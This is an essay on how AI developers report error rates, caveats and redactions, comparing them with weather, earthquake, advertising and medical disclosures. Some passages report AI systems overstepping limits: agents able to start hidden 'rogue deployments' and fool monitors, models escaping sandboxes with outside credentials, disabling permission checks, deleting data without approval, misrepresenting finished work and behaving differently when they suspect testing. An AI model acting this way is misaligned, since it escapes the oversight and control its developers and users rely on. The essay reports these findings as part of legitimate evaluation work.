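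Publishing an aggregate does not fully solve this, since it can also hide bad results. Chan also describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five parts of the work of making a biological weapon. Experts did better with GPT-4 on all five, and students did better on three. Chan argues that, taken together, the improvements are statistically significant for people with some expertise. But OpenAI treated the parts as five unrelated tests, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Whoever is right about the statistics, outsiders could have this argument only because they knew the results for each part, which is a reason to publish a breakdown rather than a single figure.

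Openness can also put a developer at a disadvantage. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real research work than influential forecasts imply. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released any of the same detail and quality. The two more open companies therefore supplied the evidence against grand claims about their technology, while Anthropic avoided the comparison. A disclosure rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.

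### Arguments for withholding

People who argue for withholding the figure usually assume both that readers will apply the average to their own case and that they will miss the caveat telling them not to.

The first premise is plausible, because a clinic manager who reads that 3.8% of an AI tool's letters contain an error probably has no other number. But some readers, such as an insurer that covers a thousand clinics, want this average. And a manager who never sees the figure may not wait for a better one. She may instead rely on a salesman's assurance or a "hallucination-free" slogan like LexisNexis's, either of which would serve her less well than a sound average.

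The second premise, that caveats get lost, is true. A journalist has room for the number but not for the paragraph beneath it, and a sales team has a motive to drop the paragraph. But a caveat that reaches only half of the people who need it may still prevent enough harm to justify publication. It may also deter people who would have benefited from the system. The disagreement is therefore about who would adopt the system under each choice, and how much they would gain or lose.

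### An invented calculation

Suppose 1,000 clinics are considering a tool that drafts letters to patients. In 900 of them, 2% of the letters would contain a serious error. In the other 100, which mostly treat rare conditions, 20% would. The average is 3.8%. Each clinic's staff can catch the errors as long as fewer than 5% of letters contain one. A clinic with the low rate would gain 1 unit by adopting the tool, counting the time saved. A clinic with the high rate would lose 12 units, because errors would get past its staff and reach patients.

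If *g* of the 900 clinics adopt the tool and *h* of the 100 do, the total effect is

*V* = *g* − 12*h*

If the developer publishes a bare 3.8%, every clinic takes this as its own rate, sees that it is under 5% and adopts the tool. The total is 900 − 1,200, or −300. If the developer adds a caveat that clinics treating rare conditions should expect many more errors, and this stops half of the 100 from adopting, the total becomes 900 − 600, or +300. The total is zero at *h* = 75, because 75 clinics losing 12 units each cancel out the 900 units gained. The caveat therefore leaves a positive total if it stops more than 25 of the 100, even if most of them still adopt the tool.

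| What the developer does | Of the 900, adopt | Of the 100, adopt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the bare figure | 900 | 100 | −300 |
| Adds a caveat that stops half of the 100 | 900 | 50 | +300 |
| Adds a breakdown that all clinics heed | 900 | 0 | +900 |
| Withholds it, and no clinic adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withholds it, and half of each group adopt anyway | 450 | 50 | −150 |
| Withholds it, and all adopt anyway | 900 | 100 | −300 |

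Withholding the figure is better than publishing it without a caveat only to the extent that it stops clinics from adopting the tool. If every clinic adopts the tool anyway, because a competitor has done so or a supplier has bundled it with other software, withholding is no better than publishing the figure without a caveat. It is 600 units worse than publishing the figure with a caveat, because the developer has also withheld the warning.

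These results depend on the assumptions. If the caveat also deterred a third of the 900, the total would fall from +300 to 0. If each of the 100 stood to lose 18 units instead of 12, publishing with a caveat that stopped half of them would bring no net benefit, and above 18 it would be worse than no adoption. For losses below 9, even publishing the figure without a caveat would do more good than harm. Withholding is therefore easiest to justify when a few deployments could suffer very badly and most would not adopt the system without the figure.

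A net total also hides who gains and who loses. In the +300 outcome, 50 clinics and their patients still lose a total of 600 units, and staff time saved elsewhere does not compensate a patient who received the wrong instructions. A developer that takes this seriously has a reason to pay for the breakdown, or to contact the 100 clinics directly if it can identify them.

### Seasonal weather forecasts

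Weather services have long had to decide how to handle seasonal forecasts, which describe an average over three months and a large area. In April 2009 the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, announced that the country was "odds on for a barbecue summer". The full forecast, reproduced in GardenForum's *Odds on for a barbecue summer*, was more careful: temperatures would probably be above average and rainfall near or below average, with a warning of heavy downpours at times.

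People remembered that the Met Office had mentioned barbecues, but rainfall that summer was 40% above the historical average, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. In August the Met Office responded to the criticism by revealing that it had put the probability of a hot, dry summer at 65%, and pointed out that it had also mentioned downpours. Plus blamed poor communication rather than poor forecasting.

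For the following winter, the Met Office tried giving probabilities. It put the chance of a warm winter at 66% (archived BBC story on News Sniffer) and the chance of a cold one at one in seven (*Met Office abandons long-term forecasts*, The Independent). The winter was one of the coldest in 31 years, and the press treated the forecast as a second failure, judging it on a single outcome despite the clearer wording.

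Neither season proves that the probabilities were wrong. The Conversation's *Can predictions of barbecue summer ever be reliable* explains that nobody can judge reliability from one probabilistic forecast, and a sound 65% forecast will miss about one time in three. If both forecasts were sound and the two seasons were independent, the chance of such a summer miss followed by a cold winter was 0.35 × 1/7, or 5%. That is low enough to raise doubts, but people singled out these two forecasts because they had failed, and a fair test would count all the seasons.

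In March 2010 the Met Office stopped issuing its seasonal forecast to the British public. In a statement printed by the outdoor news site grough (2010), it acknowledged that long-range forecasts were vital in some parts of the world and useful to specialists such as insurers and energy traders, but said they were of limited use to the public, who could not plan a holiday with them and had asked for a monthly outlook instead. The Met Office kept preparing three-month outlooks for contingency planners, and that June it still published a seasonal forecast in its *Seasonal Tropical Storm Outlook for the North Atlantic* (2010).

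An aggregate figure is more useful to an insurer covering many hospitals than to a deployer choosing one AI system for one hospital. The insurer is more like an energy trader, who places similar bets every season and can profit over the years from a forecast that is right 65% of the time. The deployer is more like a family booking its one summer holiday, which needs to know the weather for a particular week in a particular place.

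A blogger at the University of Reading did not believe that the Met Office's real reason for dropping the forecasts was their difficulty, and The Independent called the decision an embarrassing climbdown. In the BBC story, some experts wanted the Met Office to stop because the forecasts were damaging its reputation, while others wanted it to explain them better. Protecting the publisher's reputation is a poor reason to withhold a figure, since it may not benefit anyone else. A better reason is that the figure isn't useful to readers, but that can change. Farming News' *Possible return of Met Office seasonal forecasts* later reported that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts wanted the public forecasts back because the science had improved.

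In the United States, by contrast, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes an outlook for the whole Atlantic before each hurricane season. According to WMO's *NOAA forecasts below-average hurricane season* (2026), the 2026 outlook gave a 55% chance of a below-normal season, 35% of a near-normal one and 10% of an above-normal one. NOAA predicted 8 to 14 named storms, of which 3 to 6 would become hurricanes and 1 to 3 major hurricanes, with 70% confidence in these ranges. An average season has 14 named storms, seven of them hurricanes.

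A homeowner in New Orleans can't work out her own risk from a forecast of how many storms the Atlantic will produce. In its announcement, which Louisiana's emergency office reproduces in GOHSEP's *Key Factors Driving NOAA's Forecast*, NOAA states that the outlook "is not a landfall forecast", because short-term weather patterns determine where and when a storm reaches land. In 1992 the Atlantic produced only six named storms, but one of them, Andrew, devastated parts of south Florida.

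NOAA's caveat has an advantage over the Met Office's remark about downpours because it comes with advice to prepare, which suits every household whatever the number is. A reader who follows the advice loses nothing by ignoring the outlook. People may still hear "below average" and relax. Scientific American's *NOAA predicts quieter Atlantic hurricane season for 2026* (2026) reports that Ken Graham, director of the National Weather Service, told them not to, since even two storms could be big ones. His warning indicates that officials worry about this reaction, but not how many households have it. An AI developer can give similar advice by telling every deployer, whatever the average, to test the system on the deployer's own cases first.

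### Earthquake forecasts and the L'Aquila trial

Early in 2009 a long series of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician, claimed he could predict large earthquakes from emissions of radon gas, and his warnings alarmed residents. On 30 March a shock of about magnitude 4 hit the city. The next day the Major Risks Commission, an expert panel that advises the Italian government, held a short meeting there.

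The scientists at the meeting considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. Residents instead heard Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, tell a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the small shocks were discharging energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. His explanation was wrong, because small shocks don't release enough energy to make a large one less likely, and for a time they make it more likely. Early on 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

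Relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance, although families in the area traditionally slept outside after strong tremors. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. Many foreign newspapers misreported this as a conviction for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both rulings a year later.

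Nobody had given the residents a probability. De Bernardinis in effect treated a small probability as zero, and the only prominent alternative was Giuliani's method, which had no scientific support. A family could not have learned from a probability whether their own house would collapse, but they would at least have known that it was possible.

After the disaster the Italian government asked an international commission, chaired by the seismologist Thomas Jordan, what forecasters could offer. Jordan and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, concluded that no method could reliably predict individual large earthquakes in the short term. Statistical models could, however, estimate how the probability rises and falls, because earthquakes cluster in space and time. The commission expressed the change as a probability gain, the short-term probability divided by the long-term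 one:

*G* = *P*(short-term) ÷ *P*(long-term)

The gain can reach 100 or more near a burst of shocks, but the probability of a large earthquake usually stays below 1% per day. If a town's long-term probability is 1 in 100,000 per day, a gain of 100 raises it to 1 in 1,000. Reporting only the hundredfold increase would cause panic, while reporting only the 99.9% chance of a quiet day would encourage people to ignore the change. If the town evacuated every time the probability reached this level, it would have an average of 999 false alarms for each earthquake.

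In its guidelines, the commission still advised authorities to give the public regular, authoritative information about the probabilities, in quiet periods as well as crises, partly to reduce the influence of unfounded predictions. It also recommended testing the forecasting models and deciding in advance which actions to take at which probabilities, so that officials don't have to improvise.

Critics doubted that such low probabilities were useful. Wang and Rogers (2014) argued in *Earthquake Preparedness Should Not Fluctuate on a Daily or Weekly Basis* that strong buildings protect their residents every day, and that forecasts that change each week could distract from strengthening them. Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014) replied in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting Can Enhance Earthquake Preparedness* that short-term forecasts are meant to add to long-term protection, not replace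 it. People and organisations make decisions on every timescale. A hospital, for example, can check its emergency generator this week, even though it can't rebuild a wing that quickly.

In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (2010), van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi compared the costs and benefits of evacuation for L'Aquila. They found little justification for a general evacuation and favoured aiming any action at the weakest buildings on the poorest ground. A single probability for the whole region can therefore support different decisions for two houses in the same street, if each owner knows how strong their house is. An AI deployer would similarly need to know how many errors its own staff can catch.

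### What AI evaluators have pooled and redacted

In early 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the four participants but pools the main findings. Agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality and people could disable or fool them.

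These findings can help a legislator decide whether the industry needs rules, but they don't help a company choose between Google and OpenAI because they don't identify whose monitoring was weak. Pooling the findings may make developers more willing to share sensitive information, since no single developer is singled out for blame, although METR's summary does not give this reason. Customers can get some of the missing detail from separate studies listed in METR's *Updates*, which found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October.

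The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots models' success rates against their release dates, from 2023 to 2026, for cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and for skills that a model would need to copy itself or do AI research. Grouping the cyber tasks by difficulty is more informative than averaging them all, because it separates progress on beginners' tasks from progress on experts' tasks. But a bank could not use the charts to estimate how often a particular model would break into the bank's network.

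Anthropic's Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the dangers of its models, raise a harder problem because outsiders have been able to compare what Anthropic published with what it knew. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic summarized the result by saying that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

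METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) showed what this summary left out. Five of the 16 employees had first given an answer other than "unlikely", as Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. The lowest option was a chance of less than 50%, so the result would have been the same if every employee had privately put the chance at 40%.

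METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to correct the point about that participant. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably right, but readers could not have established it from the survey.

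The next Risk Report, in August, covered the speed of Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

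Both phrases fit 1.97, but "less than two" gives only an upper limit, so a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.2. A developer that publishes a range instead of an estimate should give both ends. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

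Anthropic nevertheless disclosed more in the Risk Reports than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi credits the company with volunteering much new and sometimes alarming information in August. His favourable verdict assumes that Anthropic did not silently omit the worst of it, which is hard for outsiders to check.

### When the breakdown is the dangerous part

On 5 November METR published its own study of the acceleration, based on about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. These figures come from passages Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards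 Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

METR gave Anthropic a full report of around 100 pages. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), keeps the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

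Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

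The usual remedy for a misleading average is a breakdown, as with the clinics, but here a breakdown could help a competitor a great deal by showing how much each method contributed. The total, a doubling of speed, gives a competitor little help. Publishing the total and restricting the breakdown is therefore reasonable, but it prevents other researchers from examining how METR reached its estimate. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much". METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed.

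Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's motives. KSL notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Its commercial interests and its safety argument both favoured redaction, so an outsider can't tell which one it acted on. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would still limit who could see the evidence, but Anthropic would not have chosen the audience.

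The published factor also has a narrow scope, so a software team that buys access to Claude has no reason to expect its own work to go twice as fast.

As a safeguard, METR's agreement with Anthropic still let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Any developer that restricts a figure can do the same with little effort by disclosing that the figure exists, who has seen it and which public conclusions depend on it.

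Evaluators have gained some control over publication. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review of the February Risk Report, though it redacted nothing. By October, Anthropic was developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third, with similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

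SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. If an evaluator in that tier publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is still working, found nothing of interest or failed to get approval. Announcing each review when it begins removes some of this ambiguity, because people can then ask about the outcome. Even under the old veto, Anthropic allowed METR to announce its review of the February report as soon as the review began.

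## Writing the claim and its caveats

Many people will read only the sentence that contains the published figure. A usable claim includes the system and its version, the tasks, the conditions and the outcome. It also includes the average, the spread between deployments and the one conclusion that readers must not draw. If any of these is missing, readers can easily assume that the figure applies to their own circumstances.

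### What bare claims leave out

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, when asked to cut load times across every page of a web app, succeeded "39 of 40 times". That is 97.5%, but it isn't clear whether the 40 were pages or attempts, or how much faster a page had to load to count as a success. If they were independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 99.9%. All 40 seem to come from one app, so firms with an older or messier app can't tell how well the model would do on theirs.

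Anthropic also claims that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on "typical workloads". Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) gives the components of that figure. Anthropic bills by the token, a fragment of text. It cut the price of input and output tokens by 20% and the price of re-reading stored input by 60%, and the model also uses fewer tokens per task. A customer who stores nothing and uses as many tokens as before would therefore save only 20%. To save 40%, they would have to use 25% fewer tokens, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With these components, customers can work out their own saving, which they can't do from the 40% alone.

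A claim with "up to" is weaker still. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims outputs "up to 30% faster" than those of the previous versions. A customer who noticed no change could not call this false. Reporting the typical and smallest gains would be more useful.

The name of the system can be ambiguous. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. When these block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist who asks Fable a research question may therefore get an answer from Opus 5. Anyone who publishes an accuracy rate for Fable should state whether the test included answers from the older models.

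The way a difference is calculated also affects how large it sounds. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. Help Net Security calls this a relative increase of 10.2%. It is also a gain of 8.3 percentage points, and it means Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities. All three figures are correct, and readers can calculate any of them if the publisher prints both original rates.

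### Rewriting a bare claim

The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections has records from ten deployments of 10,000 tasks each. Its marketing department proposes the sentence "Our assistant fails on only 2% of tasks." The developer can fix it in seven steps.

1. Delete "only". Whether 2% is low depends on what a failure costs the customer.
2. Name the system: "version 4.2 of our document assistant". After an update, customers can then see that the figure describes an older version.
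3. Describe the tasks and give the dates: "10,000 tasks from each of ten customers, January to March 2026".
4. State the conditions: default settings, with the output scored before anyone corrected it. A customer whose staff check every document will let fewer errors through.
5. Define the outcome. "Fails" could mean that the software crashed, that it refused the task or that it misstated a fact. Here it means that a reviewer found a serious error.
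6. Put the spread next to the average. The customers' rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.0%, and the prediction interval calculated earlier puts a new customer's rate between 0.2% and 10%.
7. Name the conclusion that readers must not draw, and tell them what to do instead.

The result is longer, but a customer can use it:

> From January to March 2026, ten customers each ran 10,000 tasks on version 4.2 of our document assistant at its default settings. Reviewers found a serious error in 2.0% of the uncorrected results, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for one customer to 8.0% for another. A new customer with similar work should expect a rate between 0.2% and 10%. Because your own rate may differ from 2.0%, we recommend checking a sample of your own tasks before you rely on the assistant.

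For a customer with 5,000 tasks a month, the range means between 10 and 500 serious errors. That is too wide to decide how many reviewers to hire, but it gives the customer a good reason to run a local test, a measurement on its own cases.

The narrow confidence interval for the average belongs in the technical notes, where customers are less likely to mistake it for their own range. The developer could also have reported the median customer's rate of 1.1%, which describes a typical customer better than the 2.0% average. An insurer covering all ten customers would still need the 2.0% figure, and the customer with the 8% rate could not have anticipated it from either number.

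A claim can warn against one wrong conclusion, perhaps two, before readers start skimming. The developer should choose one that readers are likely to draw and that would be harmful. NOAA did this when it wrote that its hurricane outlook "is not a landfall forecast". For the forecast rate of sexual content in ChatGPT discussed earlier, the best caveat might be that the rate does not apply to companion chatbots.

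The marketing department will object that a competitor can still advertise 1.5% with no caveats. One developer can't remove this disadvantage by writing well, which is a reason to require every seller to use a common format, like the fuel-economy labels discussed below.

### How developers limit their claims in system cards

System cards are longer and much more careful than launch announcements. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for hallucinations on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and described these conversations as "not a representative slice of all production traffic". The caveat is in the same paragraph as the test, and readers can infer that hallucinations should be less common in ordinary use.

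OpenAI also publishes the error in its forecasts. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. To measure the error, it simulated the previous model and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misrepresenting finished work. A factor of 1.2 either way would put the harassment rate between 7.2 and 10.3, and about half of the disallowed content categories had larger errors. These factors measure how well OpenAI forecasts its own average, so they don't help a deployer whose users differ from ChatGPT's.

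In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Sol took actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data without approval, more often than its predecessor. OpenAI warns against treating this result "as a direct measure of external deployment safety", because outside use differs from its own. The warning addresses the conclusion a software firm would be most tempted to draw, but it appears deep in Sol's card. The list of the six most important points at the start mentions the greater tendency to exceed the user's intent and adds that "absolute rates remain low", but it gives no number and omits the warning. A firm needs to know the rate to decide whether it is low enough for its own code.

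Anthropic's system cards have similar strengths and gaps. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in each section which version the company tested. It classifies one result, from a test of how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, as "inconclusive". The model's score was in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger, but the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Publishing the score with that label is better than declaring the model dangerous or leaving out the test.

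The risk ratings in the same card are harder to interpret. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Someone who hears only "low" would be reassured and not realize that the assessment had worsened. Publishers should print the previous rating beside the new one, as Anthropic does here.

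Anthropic also reports that its monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a company with ten million completions a year could have almost 1,000 such events. It could have more, since the figure counts only cases Anthropic's monitors detected during internal use.

Anthropic tested its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The drop from 21% is large, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four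 scenarios and could easily be chance.

None of these is a rate for ordinary work, where few tasks require an escape. Anthropic also cautions that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% rate may be too low even for the same tasks in a customer's deployment.

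### Caveats that disappear between the detail and the summary

METR was more precise than either developer about what it had not done. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) listed the two claims it was trying to assess, both about whether AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's research. Its evidence included tests on five tasks during ten business days of access. METR said it had not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment. It also disclosed that Anthropic had reviewed the text and had a chance to edit it.

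Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 summarizes the outside testing in one sentence at the front, saying that it "produced findings consistent with" the company's determination that the model remained far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. The sentence is accurate, and the card includes METR's full text. But a reader who stops at the summary could believe that outside testers had verified Anthropic's decision about its own threshold.

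*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found the same problem in an earlier card. Anthropic had reported that safety was worse in some respects, but less prominently than its reassuring headline. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. Simula's online summary gives this ratio but omits the rates themselves. Simula found comparable limits in cards from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about how its models compare with competitors'.

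### Why the results support the conclusion

In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published reports that listed test results and concluded that their models lacked dangerous abilities, but mostly did not explain why the results supported that conclusion or which results would have changed it. Some of the scores matched or beat those of human experts. The critics also noted that a score could depend heavily on the number of attempts. Google DeepMind raised one result on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several tries.

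Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) raised the same objection to Anthropic's November card. Anthropic had asked teams to write biology reports with the help of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but wanted to know how high the estimate would have had to be to reverse it.

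Anthropic does give some reasons. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made persistent errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The Opus 5.5 card similarly says that the model had not improved on several weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying. These reasons explain why the results support the conclusion, but not how much improvement would be enough.

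One reply to the critics in 2025 was that the tests omit long projects that depend on memory, so a model can score highly without being dangerous, and a demanding threshold is reasonable. This may be correct, but a developer that relies on it should write it next to the score, because it implies that the test is weak evidence in either direction. The developer could also name a result that would have changed its mind, such as a feasibility score of 7 out of 10 from two separate teams, without reducing expert judgement to one trigger number. Readers could then see how close the model came to that result, and check at the next release whether the developer had changed its standard.

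### "Results not typical"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising in the US, commissioned some of the most relevant experiments on how much a caveat changes what readers conclude. Its 1980 guidelines let advertisers print a customer's exceptional result, such as the loss of 50 pounds, if they added a disclosure like "results not typical". In the early 2000s, the FTC had two marketing researchers, Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis, test whether such disclosures worked.

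Researchers showed consumers advertisements with testimonials, including some for a weight-loss programme, a dietary supplement and a business opportunity, and asked what results other buyers would get. Some versions carried the words "Results not typical". Others had a blunter disclaimer that the testimonials came from a few people and that the reader was unlikely to have similar results. The FTC concluded that neither wording did enough to dispel the impression that the testimonials were representative. The researchers had made the disclaimers prominent, so poor visibility can't explain this result.

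In 2009 the FTC withdrew the old allowance. An advertiser whose testimonial is unrepresentative now has to disclose the result buyers can generally expect. In one of the FTC's examples, a woman who lost 50 pounds appears beside a statement that most women who use the product for six months lose at least 15. The FTC did not rule out that a strong disclaimer could work in a particular advertisement, but it recommended that advertisers who want to rely on a disclaimer have reliable consumer tests of it.

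A developer should expect "performance may vary" to do as little as "results not typical", because neither gives readers a number to replace the one it disclaims. An average failure rate is less vivid than a story about one woman's weight loss, though, so readers may give it up more easily. The FTC's remedy, which replaces an unusual case with a typical one, is also not enough for AI. A developer would report the 2.0% average instead of boasting about the customer with the 0.5% rate, but a customer who will see 8% also needs to know how much the rate varies between customers.

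### "Your mileage will vary"

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to account for both a biased average and a wide spread in its fuel-economy labels for new cars. It bases the miles-per-gallon figures on laboratory tests. Drivers got fewer miles per gallon than the tests implied, so from model year 1985 the EPA cut the city figure by 10% and the highway figure by 22%. By the 2000s the figures were again too high, partly because the tests left out fast driving, air conditioning and cold weather.

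The EPA added all three to its method starting with model year 2008. It expected city figures to fall by about 12% on average, and by as much as 30% for some vehicles, and highway figures to fall by about 8% on average. Labels had warned for decades that actual mileage would vary. The warning was true, but it gave drivers no reason to expect less than the stated figure rather than more. A developer that knows its tests are easier than its customers' work has to correct the average or state the direction of the error, rather than just warn that results vary.

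The 2008 label also showed roughly how much mileage varied among drivers. A sample from the EPA listed 18 miles per gallon in the city and, just below, an expected range of 15 to 21 for most drivers. The label still included the sentence about mileage varying. When the EPA redesigned the label for model year 2013, it kept that sentence but dropped the range. The 2008 design shows that a range can fit in a small space near the headline number, though it doesn't prove that buyers used the range.

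### Warning professionals about group data

A Wisconsin case gives reasons to doubt that trained professionals need less help with a group figure. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges keep consulting such scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

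The court also required every pre-sentence report that contains the scores to include a written warning. The warning must explain that COMPAS relies on group data, so it can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. It must also disclose that the program's maker keeps the method secret, that researchers had asked in some studies whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

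A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warning was unlikely to make judges more sceptical. The warning doesn't indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge who reads that "some studies have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. Most judges also can't evaluate a risk assessment tool themselves, and they work under pressure to use one. The comment was a legal argument without an experiment behind it, but its point about the strength of criticisms applies directly to AI.

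Another weakness of the warning about groups is that a judge is always sentencing one person. The warning is correct, for the reasons given under the reference class problem, but taken literally it rules out the only use she could make of the score, which she receives anyway. She might do more with a statement such as "Of 100 people with this score, about 40 were arrested again within two years, and the score cannot show which 40" (the numbers are invented). The warning about the lack of local validation is more practical, because the state can act on it by running the study.

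### Testing whether readers understood

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and made the genetic testing company 23andMe test its explanations on readers. In November 2013 the FDA ordered the company, which sold its tests directly to the public, to stop marketing its health reports without authorisation. The FDA worried that customers would act on wrong or misunderstood results. A woman with a false positive for a breast cancer variant might seek unnecessary surgery, and a patient might change the dose of a medicine without consulting a doctor.

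The company returned in 2015 with a narrower product, a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease. It had checked the test's accuracy and whether 302 people, chosen to resemble the US population, could understand the instructions and results. When the FDA authorised reports on the risk of several diseases in 2017, it made a comprehension study a condition for tests of this type. Participants must have no experience with the test or its maker, and their time to answer is limited. They must show that they understand the test's purpose, its limitations, their results, what to do next, and what else affects their risk. At least 90% of the answers on each of these concepts must be correct.

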